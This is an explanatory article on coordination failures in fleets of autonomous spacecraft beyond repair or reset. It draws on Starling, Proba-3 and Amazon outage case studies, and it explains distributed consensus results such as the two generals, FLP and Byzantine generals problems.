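# Coordination failures in teams of autonomous machines that cannot be repaired or reset

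## What changes when a team of machines cannot be repaired or reset?

Satellites that fly in formation, rovers that map the Moon together and drones that search beyond radio range are all teams of autonomous machines. Each member is an *agent*, a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without step-by-step instructions. A team can fail while most of its agents still work, for example because they act on different plans, block one another, pass a fault along, or depend on a member that is gone. A *coordination failure* is a failure of the joint task caused by how the agents depend on one another. In an office or a data centre, somebody usually fixes it by replacing the broken part or restarting the whole system. Some teams work where nobody can do either, or can't do it in time.

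A large fleet is not necessarily a team in this sense. Adams, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify fleets of spacecraft by whether the agents' decisions depend on one another and who makes them, in *Multi-Agent Swarm State of the Art Report*, a survey from NASA's Ames Research Center. A multi-agent system is a system of several agents. It is *coordinated* if the agents' decisions require interaction or consistency between them. It is *distributed* if, in addition, several agents take part in decisions for the whole system instead of leaving them to a central controller. A fleet of spacecraft with all these properties is a swarm. In a constellation of independent satellites, by contrast, the overall job splits into pieces that each satellite does without coordinating with the rest.

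The survey scores this from 1 to 4, and a higher score means that more of a fleet's success depends on agreement between its machines. COSMIC-2, six weather satellites that work independently, gets a 1. Two software experiments on Starling, a group of four small satellites that NASA launched in 2023, get a 4. Large fleets don't necessarily coordinate more. Starlink has thousands of satellites but, according to the survey, little or no coordination between them. Craft that fly in close formation don't necessarily coordinate among themselves either. The planned HelioSwarm mission has a hub and nine smaller craft, but operators on Earth will compute all the plans and the hub will only relay them. No mission has yet shown coordinated, distributed recovery from faults in flight.

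### Four satellites and one plan

Imagine four small satellites, A, B, C and D, in orbit around the Moon. They watch its night side for the brief flashes of meteoroids striking the ground. One camera cannot tell a flash from a cosmic ray hitting its detector, so a sighting counts only if two satellites were watching the same patch at the same moment. A shared plan lists who watches which patch and when. Each satellite carries its own copy, and they exchange changes over *crosslinks*, direct radio links between spacecraft. The Moon blocks their view of Earth for part of each orbit.

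If the four satellites worked independently, losing one would remove a quarter of the observations. Because they work in pairs, it removes half, since the remaining three can form only one pair. Disagreement about the plan can lose even more observations. Suppose the old plan puts A and B on patch 1 and C and D on patch 2, and a new plan moves A and C to patch 3 and B and D to patch 4. If the new plan reaches only A and D, then A watches patch 3, D watches patch 4, B stays on patch 1 and C stays on patch 2. All four satellites still work, but they produce no usable sightings because no two are watching the same patch.

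### Faults, errors and failures

The terms for analysing such events come from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates three things that everyday speech does not distinguish. A *fault* is the cause, either a defect inside the system or a disturbance from outside. An *error* is the part of the system's state that is wrong as a result. A *failure* occurs when the error reaches the system's output and the system no longer delivers correct service. For example, a stray particle flips a bit in B's memory (the fault). This makes the start time for patch 1 wrong in B's copy of the plan (the error), so B turns its camera ten minutes late (the failure). Many faults never cause a failure. B may never read that part of its memory, or new data may overwrite the flipped bit first.

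The chain then repeats at the level of the team. B's failure is a fault in the team, and the team fails only if nothing compensates for it. In the case of the half-delivered plan, it is hard to identify any satellite as faulty, because one message was lost and four programs ran exactly as written. The fault lies in the rules for exchanging plans, and every satellite carries a copy of it. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a development fault, meaning one that people introduced before launch.

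Seen from the rest of the team, a member can go wrong in several ways, and they call for different defences.

- D may *crash*: it stops and sends nothing more.
- D may work perfectly while its *messages get lost*. Truszkowski, Hinchey and colleagues, in *Autonomous and Autonomic Systems*, writing largely from within NASA in 2004, expected links between craft, and links to the ground, to suffer long delays or complete outages for extended periods. To A, a lost link and a dead D look the same.
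- D may suffer a *partial* fault. Its camera is dead but its radio and thrusters are fine, so it can relay messages and cannot observe. A rule that sorts members into alive and dead will handle this badly.
- D may have a *Byzantine* fault, which means that it behaves arbitrarily. It might report to A that it has taken patch 1 and to B that it has not. No malice is necessary; a damaged memory or a marginal radio can be enough.

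A crash is the easiest of these failures to plan for, so designers often build units to stop sending messages when they detect a fault in themselves, rather than send nonsense. This helps only with faults that a unit can detect.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide what they require of such a system into *safety* and *liveness* properties. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as two satellites coming within a kilometre of each other. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as every patch on the list getting its two watchers.

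A safety property is violated at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property has no such moment, because the good thing it requires may still happen. If patch 3 has waited a week for its second watcher, the watcher may still come tomorrow. An agent can therefore never directly observe that a liveness property has failed. It can only set a deadline and treat a missed deadline as a failure, which will sometimes be wrong.

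Engineers of single spacecraft put heavy emphasis on safety. A craft in trouble enters *safe mode*, in which it runs only essential systems while it waits for help. VISORS, a planned pair of satellites that will fly as one telescope, extends this approach to a formation. According to Adams and colleagues, its fault system always picks the most conservative response, keeps the two craft safe and leaves anything complicated to operators on the ground. This trades liveness for safety, which is sensible as long as operators will eventually send instructions. If no instructions will ever come, four satellites that wait safely for them fail at their task just as four dead ones would.

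### What a reset does on the ground

A *reset* puts the whole system back into a known good state from outside. It is crude but works surprisingly often. *Microreboot*, a Stanford study of recovery in Internet services by Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, gives several reasons. A reboot returns software to its start state, which is often the state that people understand and have tested best. It reclaims memory and other resources that a program has failed to release. It does not depend on the rebooting system working correctly, and nobody needs to know what caused the failure. Operators of large services therefore restore service first and look for the bug later. When one machine fails, they shift its work elsewhere, reboot it and let it rejoin.

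In a network, a reset can also erase information the machines have exchanged. Amazon's storage service S3 had a long outage in July 2008. Its servers shared information about the system's state by gossip, a scheme in which machines pass information to one another until it has reached all of them. A handful of messages had a single wrong bit but were still readable, so the servers accepted them and the bad information spread. According to Amazon's account, quoted in the trade publication Data Center Knowledge, engineers stopped all communication between the servers, shut down the components that processed requests, cleared the system's state and started again. Stopping and clearing took about half an hour, and restoring communication took over three hours more. Restarting the servers one at a time would probably have achieved little, since each would have picked up the bad information again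 from its neighbours.

The outage of another Amazon service in October 2025 better illustrates how long people with direct access to a system can take to repair it. Two automated programs collided while updating the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. The collision wiped the addresses and left the shared records so inconsistent that none of the programs could apply another update. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers took 50 minutes to find the source and a little over two and a half hours in total to find it and restore the addresses by hand.

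The trouble continued after the database recovered. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had a huge number of expired leases to renew, and the renewals timed out before it could finish them, which created more work. The engineers had no recovery procedure for this, so they tried several things. Almost two hours after the database's recovery, they reduced the flow of incoming work and began restarting selected machines. That emptied the queues, and all the leases were in place a little over an hour later.

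### What is lost out of reach

Each of the four satellites around the Moon can still reboot itself, and a simple timer can force a reboot when the main program hangs, but nobody can stop all four at once. If B reboots alone and requests the current plan from A, it gets whatever A has, right or wrong. Designers can build in a command that makes every satellite clear its records, but one of the four has to send it, it has to reach the other three, and the sender may be the satellite with the fault. Candea and colleagues valued the reboot mainly because it does not depend on the thing it repairs, an advantage that a team loses when it has to reset itself. *Self-stabilisation* is the problem of whether such a team can still return to correct behaviour from any starting state.

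A team that cannot be repaired or reset usually does not get lost members back. Truszkowski and colleagues proposed two substitutes for repair: a spacecraft with damaged software could request a fresh copy from another, and a surviving spacecraft could move into the place of a lost one. Copying software takes some radio time, while moving a spacecraft uses fuel and still leaves a team of four with three members.

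Engineers have almost no time to think. Amazon's servers sat in racks while its engineers experimented, but a satellite in low lunar orbit moves at more than a kilometre and a half per second whether or not its computer is working, and its battery runs down if its solar panels point the wrong way.

### Grades of "no repair"

Machines said to be beyond repair are rarely completely so. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish repair from fault tolerance by whether an external agent is needed, and they count reloading software remotely as repair. An operator who radios a patch to a satellite has therefore repaired it. They reserve the term "closed systems" for those whose faults nobody can practically remove, such as the hardware of a deep space probe. They add that repair is itself a kind of fault tolerance if the system is defined broadly enough to include the people who carry it out. What a team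 can recover from therefore depends largely on who counts as part of the system when a fault occurs. This section distinguishes four situations.

1. Operators can change the software but cannot touch the hardware. This is the ordinary condition of a satellite in good contact. PY4, a group of four small satellites in low Earth orbit, accepted software updates by radio.
2. Contact is delayed or rare. Radio signals took about eight minutes to reach Earth from the two MarCO craft as they passed Mars in 2018, and a satellite behind the Moon hears nothing until it comes round again. A reset exists, but the failure may run its course before the command arrives.
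3. There is no contact at all, because the radio has died, because someone is jamming it, or because the mission goes where no signal reaches. Whatever the team can do for itself is all the recovery there will be.
4. A reset is possible, but it does not undo the damage. Clearing four memories does not put fuel back into a tank or separate two satellites that have collided.

Irreversible damage can accompany any of the other three situations, and people with a background in computing can easily overlook it. Candea and colleagues could recommend frequent reboots partly because an Internet service handles many short requests, so a reboot loses only a small fraction of a day's work. They also required programs to keep all important data in a separate store that survives the reboot, but a machine cannot save its fuel or position this way.

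Operators who are in contact with a team can review its plans before it acts. When Starling's satellites planned their own manoeuvres, the planner was limited to a total change of speed of 0.6 metres per second for normal station-keeping, and 0.292 metres per second for any single manoeuvre. People on the ground also checked each plan for possible collisions and decided whether it could go ahead. A team beyond contact can still follow preset limits, but people can't review its plans.

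### Four questions to ask of a failure

These differences suggest four questions for comparing coordination failures. Does the failure persist after its cause has gone? Does it spread from agent to agent? Does it use up something that nobody can replace? Can the agents notice it themselves? On the ground, all four matter less because a reset can end a persistent failure, stop a spreading one, and bring in people who can notice problems and order spare parts. When nobody can reach the team, the answers largely determine whether it survives. The table applies these questions to the four imagined satellites.

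| Failure | Persists? | Spreads? | Uses up what nobody can replace? | Can the agents notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's computer dies for good | Its cause never goes | Not by itself | Yes, one member | Yes, as silence, which may also be a lost link |
| A lost message leaves two versions of the plan in use | Yes, until the satellites compare versions | Not by itself | Only observing time | Only if they exchange version numbers |
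| A wrong bit enters the plan and the others copy it | Yes | Yes | Observing time, and fuel if the plan includes manoeuvres | Only with a check such as a checksum |
| A and B keep moving aside for each other | It can | It can, if C and D must also make way | Yes, fuel | With difficulty, since each move looks reasonable |

D's death is the most dramatic failure in the table, but in some ways the mildest, because it is visible, it stays confined to D, and the designers can decide before launch what the other three satellites should do. The mutual dodging may use up all the fuel in two satellites, even though no part was broken when it started.

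Noticing is probably the hardest of the four to ensure. The Amazon engineers could look at the whole system from outside. A satellite has only its own records and whatever its neighbours last sent, some of it already out of date, so it can't see the state of all four satellites at the same moment. Satellite A may have a correct plan, a working camera and a full tank, and still have no direct evidence that the team has stopped producing anything.

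## What has gone wrong in spacecraft fleets so far?

Few fleets have flown whose members depend on one another's decisions, and even fewer have a public record of what went wrong. The widest inventory is the NASA survey by Adams and colleagues, which covers 50 systems, from pairs of satellites weighing under ten kilograms each to Starlink. It provides limited evidence about coordination failures because it includes planned missions and a few single spacecraft, and many of the fleets that did fly coordinate very little. It also rates what each system can do rather than recording failures.

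The survey's main finding on faults is that no fleet has yet recovered from one by coordinating among its own members. NASA's Ames Research Center produced the survey and also ran Starling, the mission rated highest in it, so Ames is partly admitting a limitation of its own work. In most fleets, the only defence against losing a spacecraft is having others that can carry on, with no formal procedure for recovery. Ground controllers have directed the rearrangement of some fleets after a fault.

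Independent satellites such as COSMIC-2's can keep operating after one is lost, but a telescope formed by two satellites stops working if either is lost.

Automated fault management has advanced further on single spacecraft than on teams. NASA's Remote Agent Experiment combined it with automated planning on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. OPS-SAT, which the European Space Agency (ESA) launched in 2019, ran machine-learning software for detecting and isolating faults. In a team, the healthy members would also have to work out together what is wrong with the faulty one, divide its tasks among themselves and replan their paths. Adams and colleagues give this sequence as an example of a complex joint decision. VISORS, their leading example of fault management for a formation, has not yet flown.

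Spare members also don't help when a single event destroys the whole fleet. NASA built eight small satellites for a networking test called EDSN and lost all eight in November 2015 when their rocket failed. This was a *common-cause failure*, in which several agents fail from one shared cause. A follow-on mission, Nodes, ran a smaller version of the test in 2016 with two satellites, one of which relayed commands from the ground to the other.

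### Starling's gap of 3,000 kilometres

The most detailed public account of problems in a coordinating fleet comes from Starling, a group of four satellites launched on 17 July 2023 into an orbit about 575 kilometres high. They were meant to test a crosslink network, joint planning of observations, navigation by camera, and manoeuvres that the satellites planned themselves. *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes what went wrong. The satellites drifted for six weeks while engineers checked them. All four were then supposed to manoeuvre into a line, one behind another on nearly the same orbit. But by then a leak in Starling-1's propulsion system had lowered its orbit, and it was more than 3,000 kilometres from the others and unable to manoeuvre.

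A small loss of height can open such a gap. A lower orbit takes less time to complete, and on nearly circular orbits the lower satellite gains about 3π times the difference in height on every lap. A satellite half a kilometre lower would gain nearly 5 kilometres per lap. At Starling's altitude a lap takes 96 minutes, so it would gain about 3,000 kilometres in six weeks.

Starling-1 could not return to the other three satellites, so engineers at NASA Ames decided to move them towards it. After some failed attempts, which Miller and colleagues attribute to various spacecraft issues, Starlings 2, 3 and 4 changed their orbits to close the gap. The engineers allowed more time for the approach than originally planned so that the satellites would drift more slowly as they neared one another. The fleet reached its intended spacing in mid-November, four months after launch. The three mobile satellites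 then made weekly corrections to keep the spacing at 60 to 100 kilometres.

In March 2024 the same three satellites moved again, this time into a formation that is safer if control fails. In a simple line, only the distance along the orbit keeps two satellites apart, and a small error in speed gradually reduces it. The new orbits added vertical and sideways separations that are never both zero at the same time, so a satellite that drifts along the line passes its neighbour at a distance instead of hitting it. This was useful because one of the three could not steer reliably.

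To close the original gap without help from the ground, the three healthy satellites would have had to detect that Starling-1 was moving away, determine that it could not come back, agree that following it was worth the fuel, and plan three compatible manoeuvres. They had no software that could do this, and a flight dynamics team equivalent to fewer than two full-time posts did it for them.

### An update that could not get through

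Starling-1 also had a hardware fault that limited what the ground could send it by radio. The mission's most ambitious software, Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy (DSA), let the satellites jointly decide which GPS signals each would monitor to study the upper atmosphere. Starling-1 never successfully received a necessary update to this software, so it never joined the network for the experiment. The other three satellites ran the experiment and repeatedly agreed on a plan, but the planned test with four never took place.

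The obvious workaround was to send the update to a healthy satellite, which would pass the file on over the crosslink. Truszkowski and colleagues had proposed much the same remedy two decades earlier for a spacecraft with damaged software. By most measures, Starling's network seemed capable of this. The satellites always found each other within five minutes, and messages typically crossed the whole formation in under a second. The links worked so well that engineers could test relaying only by switching off part of the middle satellite's radio.

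The radios worked at all four of their speeds, but files larger than about 50 kilobytes did not arrive reliably. The team tried several protocols and methods but could not get past that limit, which was too low for the update. There had been little sign of this problem because short messages went through well and the network's general reliability was typically far above 90%. A fleet can be good at exchanging the small messages it needs every second for coordination and still be unable to transfer a large file needed for a repair.

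The team solved the transfer problem in the mission's extension, called Starling 1.5. New software resends the segments of a file that fail to arrive, and it responds to events instead of following a fixed timetable. In results presented in 2026, the satellites repeatedly transferred 10-megabyte files, 200 times the old limit, across multiple 60-minute network interruptions. Breaks of that length are normal for craft that pass behind a planet or moon, so the new software removes one obstacle to mutual repair, but others remain. Presumably both satellites must run the software, so one that lacks it cannot use it to catch up. The receiving satellite must also be healthy enough to install and start what it gets.

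The extension also gave the onboard software more control over hardware. DSA's decisions had changed only software settings in the original mission, but now it could repeatedly set up and take down the crosslink network, depending on the satellites' measurements and their position in orbit. This saves electricity, but a wrong decision can now cut the link the satellites would use to correct it. The extension's plans also included a test of traffic coordination with Starlink.

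Spacecraft far from Earth can't use GPS, so Starling was meant to show that several satellites could work out their own orbits by photographing one another and sharing the sightings. Hardware problems also stopped both attempts at this in May 2024. Engineers later tested a copy of the software on the ground, using images from an earlier flight experiment and simulated links between satellites, and it produced reasonable estimates. This supports the method, but it did not test the radios and computers that would be used in orbit.

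### ROMEO and the manoeuvres it never made

Weekly corrections by hand are manageable for four satellites but impractical for four hundred. ROMEO, an experiment on Starling, was supposed to automate them. Its software had to determine each satellite's orbit, plan manoeuvres to keep the formation, and issue the commands. Each run took 48 hours. In the first half, the software would make a plan and send it to the ground for the collision check and a final "go" or "no go". The second half was for carrying out the plan. ROMEO never executed a manoeuvre during the main mission.

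The trouble began with the software that estimates the orbit from GPS data. In December 2023 and January 2024, it was slow to settle on an answer and did not stay settled. The first manoeuvre plan appeared on 1 February 2024 and called for a total change of speed of 4.56 metres per second, against the limit of 0.6. Applied entirely along the direction of flight, that change would raise a satellite at Starling's altitude by more than eight kilometres, and half a kilometre is enough to scatter a formation within weeks. Later plans came down to about 1.2 metres per second, which still broke the limits. In March the software stopped producing plans.

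The engineers found that the satellites' estimates of their orbits closely matched the size and shape computed on the ground, but had errors in the orbital plane's tilt to the equator and in the direction of that tilt. Both errors rose and fell in a 300-day cycle. This pointed to a mistake in converting between two reference frames, one that turns with the Earth and one that stays fixed against the stars. Such conversions are routine in spaceflight because GPS receivers report positions relative to the turning Earth, while orbit calculations need the fixed frame.

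An error like this is very hard to detect on board. A 300-day cycle hardly changes in 48 hours, so the estimate looks steady. Comparing estimates with neighbouring satellites would probably not have helped either. If all the satellites made the same wrong conversion, the error would rotate all their estimated orbits in nearly the same way, and the calculated distances between them would still be about right. The ground team could see the error because it had worked out the orbits independently.

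It is reasonable to suspect that this error caused the oversized plans, although Miller and colleagues do not say so. The plans met every requirement once the team gave up on correcting the estimate and used the GPS receiver's own position solution instead. Another fault then appeared in a rehearsal, with the software unable to command the satellite, when ROMEO issued its commands at the wrong times. A satellite at that height covers about 450 kilometres a minute, so a correct manoeuvre made a minute late happens in the wrong place.

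Fixed limits on fuel use were enough to reject the plan for 4.56 metres per second, and a team of machines beyond contact could carry such limits with it. People found the other two faults only because they had a second estimate to compare and insisted on a rehearsal. The mission team planned to keep working on both faults during the extension. In June 2026 Adams and colleagues still described ROMEO as only partly successful. They expect the first fully autonomous formation flight with more than two spacecraft to come from SWARM-EX, a mission of three small satellites that was due for launch in 2026.

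### Proba-3 loses half of its telescope

Autonomous formation flying did work on ESA's Proba-3, a pair of satellites launched in December 2024. Both are needed to photograph the Sun's faint atmosphere, because the Occulter has to block the Sun's bright disc while the Coronagraph takes the pictures. They fly 150 metres apart with millimetre precision and can hold that position for several hours without control from the ground, according to ESA's *Proba-3 fills the solar observation gap*.

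In the weekend of 14–15 February 2026, something went wrong on the Coronagraph. ESA's *Work ongoing to restore contact with Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. An anomaly set off a chain reaction in which the craft progressively lost control of its orientation.
2. The same chain reaction kept it from entering safe mode, as it should have done.
3. Its solar panel no longer faced the Sun, and the battery drained quickly.
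4. The craft dropped into survival mode, a still more basic state in which only minimal electronics run and no data reach the ground.

The second step is the most worrying for team designers because the fault also took away the spacecraft's basic protection. Plans for coping with a faulty spacecraft tend to assume that it can still point its solar panel at the Sun and wait.

ESA later traced the cause to software. According to the mission manager, Damien Galano, quoted in Zimmerman's *Science operations about to resume on Europe's two-satellite Proba-3 space telescope*, an operation performed in February had triggered the chain reaction, and engineers had since patched the root cause and repeated the operation without trouble. Galano doesn't identify the operation, but his statement suggests that no part of the Coronagraph had to break for the craft to be lost. In the terms of Avižienis and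 colleagues, this was a development fault.

The Occulter kept working but could do little to help. It normally sends instructions to the Coronagraph over a radio link, but that link had been down since 14 February. It also could not turn the Coronagraph's panel towards the Sun or supply it with power. The two craft were about 4 kilometres apart and not flying in formation when the trouble started, and the Coronagraph then drifted away. The initial distance was probably lucky, since at 150 metres a drifting Coronagraph might have become a collision risk.

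The Occulter might have been able to inspect the Coronagraph. Adams and colleagues list inspection by a neighbour among the ways to diagnose a craft that cannot diagnose itself, and in early March ESA was investigating how the Occulter could safely approach the Coronagraph and observe its orientation. The difficulty was that this would have sent the mission's one healthy craft towards a partner that was out of control and whose exact position nobody knew. The observations that ESA and its contractors later described were made from Earth.

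Even from there, the search was hard, because the pair's orbit reaches 60,000 kilometres from Earth, far above the navigation satellites, and a silent craft can't report its position. ESA assembled a team at the mission's control centre in Redu, Belgium, and obtained observations from two commercial telescope networks and a German radar. In the telescope data, the Coronagraph appeared as a dot that dimmed and brightened in a regular pattern, which suggested a slow spin. The engineers wanted to know the speed and direction of that spin so they could send commands when the panel faced the Sun and the receiver might have enough power to pick them up.

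Redwire, which assembled and tested the spacecraft and supplied its onboard computer, has published an account of the rescue. It is a supplier's success story, but it includes the failures. The engineers tested at least four theories without restoring contact. Measurements of the spin then let them predict when the craft would face the Sun. On 18 March the ground station at Villafranca in Spain received data. The next day ESA's *Proba-3's Coronagraph is alive!* (2026) reported that the craft was stable in safe mode, with its panel facing the Sun.

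A month in the cold had left the fuel tank half frozen, so the craft had to warm up before it could use its propulsion. The link to the Occulter came back after a few days, and by 1 April the engineers could take the Coronagraph out of safe mode and control it manually. Both satellites then received new software. In early June they successfully flew in formation for the first time since the recovery, and an image of the Sun's atmosphere from 4 June confirmed that the main instrument was undamaged (ESA, 2026). Routine science also resumed, and the pair created its 65th artificial eclipse between July and September (ESA, 2026).

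Joint observations stopped for more than three and a half months, although the Coronagraph was silent for only about one month. Restoring contact with a lost spacecraft is a small part of returning it to a team. Before the two spacecraft could fly 150 metres apart again, people had to be confident that the Coronagraph would not fail the same way at close range.

### Faults in single craft, repaired by people

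Nearly all of these problems began inside individual spacecraft, with a leak, a limited radio, a wrong conversion or flawed software. They affected the whole team because the job needed several craft at once. These are coordination failures in the broad sense, which includes joint tasks that fail because of a fault in one agent. Starling's limit on file size is closer to the narrow sense, because the weakness was in the exchange between satellites. Neither mission's published account describes healthy craft waiting for one another forever, dodging each other until they ran out of fuel, or spreading a bad plan among themselves.

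Spacecraft fleets have had hardly any opportunity to suffer coordination failures, so the lack of recorded failures does not show that they are rare. DSA's joint decisions concerned which GPS signals to monitor, and a bad choice meant losing some data. ROMEO's plans never moved a satellite. Proba-3 has only two spacecraft, and one sends instructions to the other. Even a longer record without failures would be weak evidence. If one in four coordinating missions suffered a deadlock, in which agents wait for each other and none can move, ten missions in a row would still avoid it about 6% of the time. Probably fewer than ten missions have yet flown with enough shared decision-making to count.

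The repairs also depended on resources outside the fleet, such as a separate calculation of the orbits, telescopes that could see a silent craft, and engineers who could write new software. Designers can put some substitutes on board, such as a second orbit calculation written by different people. The engineers' ability to drop one theory and think of another is much harder to replace. AstronautiNEWS's *La missione Proba-3 è pronta a tornare al lavoro* (2026) describes the February anomaly as one previously considered extremely improbable. Onboard fault software usually contains responses to the faults its designers expected, and they are unlikely to have prioritized one they thought so improbable.

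## Why do agents end up acting on different plans?

The three Starling satellites that ran the DSA experiment repeatedly agreed on observing plans and then lost that agreement, often within seconds. This could happen without any malfunction.

*Advancing Autonomy in Distributed Space Systems*, by Adams, Frank and colleagues, describes how the software reached a plan. In every cycle, each satellite listed the GPS satellites it could see, scored how useful it would be to monitor each one, and sent the scores to the other two. All three then solved the same optimisation problem to divide the GPS signals among themselves, within a limit per satellite. They had no vote or leader. Three copies of the same program should produce the same answer if given the same inputs.

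The experiment counted a cycle as *consensus* only if all the satellites had the same plan. Miller and colleagues analyse about an hour and a half of operation in March 2024, when the satellites agreed in 893 of 2,709 cycles, or about one in three. (They give the length of a cycle as one second, but the period lasted 5,741 seconds, so counting in cycles is safer.) After a lapse, the satellites took 2.04 seconds on average to agree again, and 46 seconds at worst. This was well within the goal of five minutes, but the goal was lenient, since a team could meet it while disagreeing most of the time, as this one did.

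### Same program, different inputs

Changes in which GPS satellites the spacecraft could see caused some of the lapses. In one case, Starling-3 lost sight of four GPS satellites and produced a different plan from the other two spacecraft. Three of the four satellites came back into view over the next two cycles, and each change altered the problem the software had to solve. The spacecraft agreed again three cycles after the lapse began, once the lists of visible satellites had stopped changing. Changes in the network or in the scores can have the same effect, because one spacecraft briefly has newer information than the others.

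These lapses ended quickly because the software made a new plan from scratch in every cycle. Disagreement lasts longer when a computer's past choices affect its later ones. NASA's *Test Stories*, a wiki page on failures of agreement, describes how this can happen in a common control system design. Each computer reads three sensors and uses the middle value. If a sensor's reading is too far from the last value used, the computer replaces it with zero.

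Suppose three sensors read 9, about 0 and −9, with the middle reading fluctuating slightly, and the computers reject any sensor more than 10 away from the middle reading. One computer reads the middle sensor at +2 and rejects the sensor at −9, which is 11 away. Another reads it a moment later at −2 and rejects the sensor at +9. The two computers have rejected different sensors, though none has failed. If the middle reading later drifts down to −9.5, the first computer will use about 0 and the second will use about −9.

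### What a lapse costs

A lapse in an observing plan does little harm. At 01:19:07 on 22 March, after four cycles of agreement, Starling-3 alone produced a new plan. It reassigned GPS satellite number 8 from Starling-3 to Starling-4, which was still using the old plan. If each craft followed its own version, no craft monitored number 8 for one cycle. Even then, no data was actually lost, because the limit on signals was artificial and every craft sent its complete GPS data to the ground.

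The same lapse could be dangerous during a manoeuvre. Suppose a satellite makes the largest single manoeuvre that ROMEO's limits allowed, 0.292 metres per second, along its direction of flight, while its neighbour follows a different plan and does not make the matching change. On a nearly circular orbit, the distance between them would then change at three times that rate on average, or about 76 kilometres a day. Starling's smallest gap, 60 kilometres, could close in about 19 hours. Stopping the drift would take another manoeuvre of the same size, and the fuel used for both would be lost.

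An observing plan can be wrong for a few seconds as long as the next cycle corrects it. For a manoeuvre, the satellites need to agree before any of them fires a thruster, and how quickly they can regain agreement afterwards matters much less.

### Two satellites and an unreliable link

Two agents cannot be certain that they agree on a plan if the link between them can lose messages. Suppose satellite A has a new plan that works only if both A and B switch to it at noon. A sends the plan, but cannot know that it arrived until B confirms. B confirms, but cannot know that the confirmation arrived, and without it A may stay with the old plan. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A would not know whether that message arrived. Computer scientists call this the *two generals problem*, after a story about two generals who must both attack or both retreat, and whose messengers might never arrive.

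Sending more confirmations does not help. Suppose some set of rules guarantees that by noon either both satellites switch or both stay, and that both switch in at least some cases. If no message arrives, both must stay, because B has not received the new plan. Of the cases where both switch, take one in which the fewest messages arrive. The sender of the last message to arrive receives nothing afterwards, so it would have the same information if that message had been lost, and it would still switch. By the guarantee, the other satellite would have to switch as well. Both would then switch with one fewer message arriving, which contradicts the choice of a case with the fewest.

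Designers can still make a mismatch very unlikely by sending several copies of each message. If each copy has a 90% chance of arriving and losses are independent, five copies will all be lost only about once in 100,000 attempts. In space, though, losses often aren't independent. If an antenna points the wrong way or the Moon blocks the signal, all five copies are lost.

Designers can also choose which mismatch to risk. If A switches without waiting for B's confirmation, A may switch alone, but if A waits, B may switch alone because its confirmation was lost. In a satellite formation, it would make sense to put the risk of switching alone on the satellite whose manoeuvre takes it away from the others.

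### Late messages and a silent member

Agreement is difficult even when no messages are lost, if they can be late. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), considered a group of agents that must agree on one of two options. Every message eventually arrives, exactly once and undamaged, but it may take arbitrarily long. The agents have no synchronised clocks, and one of them may crash without warning, so the others cannot tell a crashed agent from a slow one. Under these conditions, no deterministic set of rules (one that leaves nothing to chance) can guarantee that the group ever decides.

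The proof tracks whether the outcome is still open. If four satellites must choose between keeping their plan and switching, the team is *undecided* while both outcomes are still possible and *settled* once only one is, even if no satellite knows it yet.

1. **The team can start undecided.** Suppose every possible start were settled. Arrange the starts in a chain so that each differs from the next only in what one satellite prefers. Somewhere in the chain, a start that leads to "keep" is next to one that leads to "switch", and they differ only in, say, C's preference. If C crashes before it sends anything, the other three see the same events in both cases and must make the same decision. So at least one of the two starts was undecided after all.
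2. **An undecided team can receive any waiting message and still be undecided.** Suppose instead that a message to C always settles the matter. Then there must be a point where it settles on "keep" if it arrives before some other event and on "switch" if it arrives after. If the other event happens at D, the order cannot matter, since neither event affects the other. If it happens at C, only C knows the order. Should C now go silent, the others have to decide without it, because it may have crashed. But C may only be slow, and when it resumes, its record of the order can still require either outcome. The others' decision would then be wrong in one of the two cases.
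3. **This can go on for ever.** Let each satellite in turn receive its oldest waiting message, with the delays arranged as in step 2. Every message arrives, and the team never decides.

No satellite crashes in that endless run, but the satellites never reach a decision because their rules have to allow for a crash. The rules can still guarantee that no two satellites decide differently (a safety property), but they cannot also guarantee that the satellites eventually decide (liveness).

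Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of reaching agreement in practice, under more realistic assumptions about timing or with weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1 instead of with certainty.

The usual assumption is that messages have a maximum delay, so an agent can set a deadline for receiving them. Lamport, Shostak and Pease give the rule in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). If a message takes at most μ to prepare and deliver, and the clocks differ by at most τ, then a message that the sender is due to start preparing at time T on its own clock should arrive by T + μ + τ on the receiver's clock. If it hasn't arrived by then, the sender or the link is faulty.

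The deadline μ is hard to choose. Two satellites on opposite sides of the Moon may be out of contact for much of an hour. If the deadline were ten seconds, the team would declare healthy satellites dead on every orbit, but an hour-long deadline could delay the detection of a dead one by an hour. A timetable can account for the Moon blocking signals, because the Moon's position is predictable, but not for a radio that needs three attempts to restart.

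The other solution is randomness. In a simple version, satellites that can't settle on an option each toss a coin and try again. With four satellites, all the coins match one time in eight, so the chance of failing 50 times in a row is about 1 in 800, and it keeps shrinking with more rounds. They could in principle fail forever, but the probability of that is zero. The drawback for spacecraft is that nobody can say in advance how many rounds they will need, and the orbit may fix the time of a manoeuvre.

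### One liar among three, and among four

The agents described so far either follow the rules or stop. An agent with a Byzantine fault may send different messages to different agents. The name comes from Lamport and colleagues, who described generals of the Byzantine army, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a battle plan. Lamport later explained that he took the generals from the two generals problem because he had noticed that problems presented as stories get more attention.

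In the Byzantine generals problem, one agent sends an order to the rest. All the working receivers must follow the same order, and if the sender is working, they must follow the order it sent. Three agents cannot guarantee this if one of them is faulty and messages are unsigned. Suppose agent A sends either "switch" or "stay" to each of agents B and C, who then tell each other what they received.

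- *C is faulty.* A sends "switch" to both. C falsely tells B that A's order was "stay". Since A is working, B must switch.
- *A is faulty.* A sends "switch" to B and "stay" to C. C truthfully tells B that the order was "stay".

B receives the same messages in both cases, "switch" from A and "stay" from C. It has to switch in the first case, so it also switches in the second. By the same reasoning, C must follow the order it received from A, so it stays in the second case. The two working agents then act on different orders. More rounds of messages do not help, because a faulty agent can keep its false claims consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because equally plausible "proofs" in this field have been wrong. However, a rigorous proof confirms this result.

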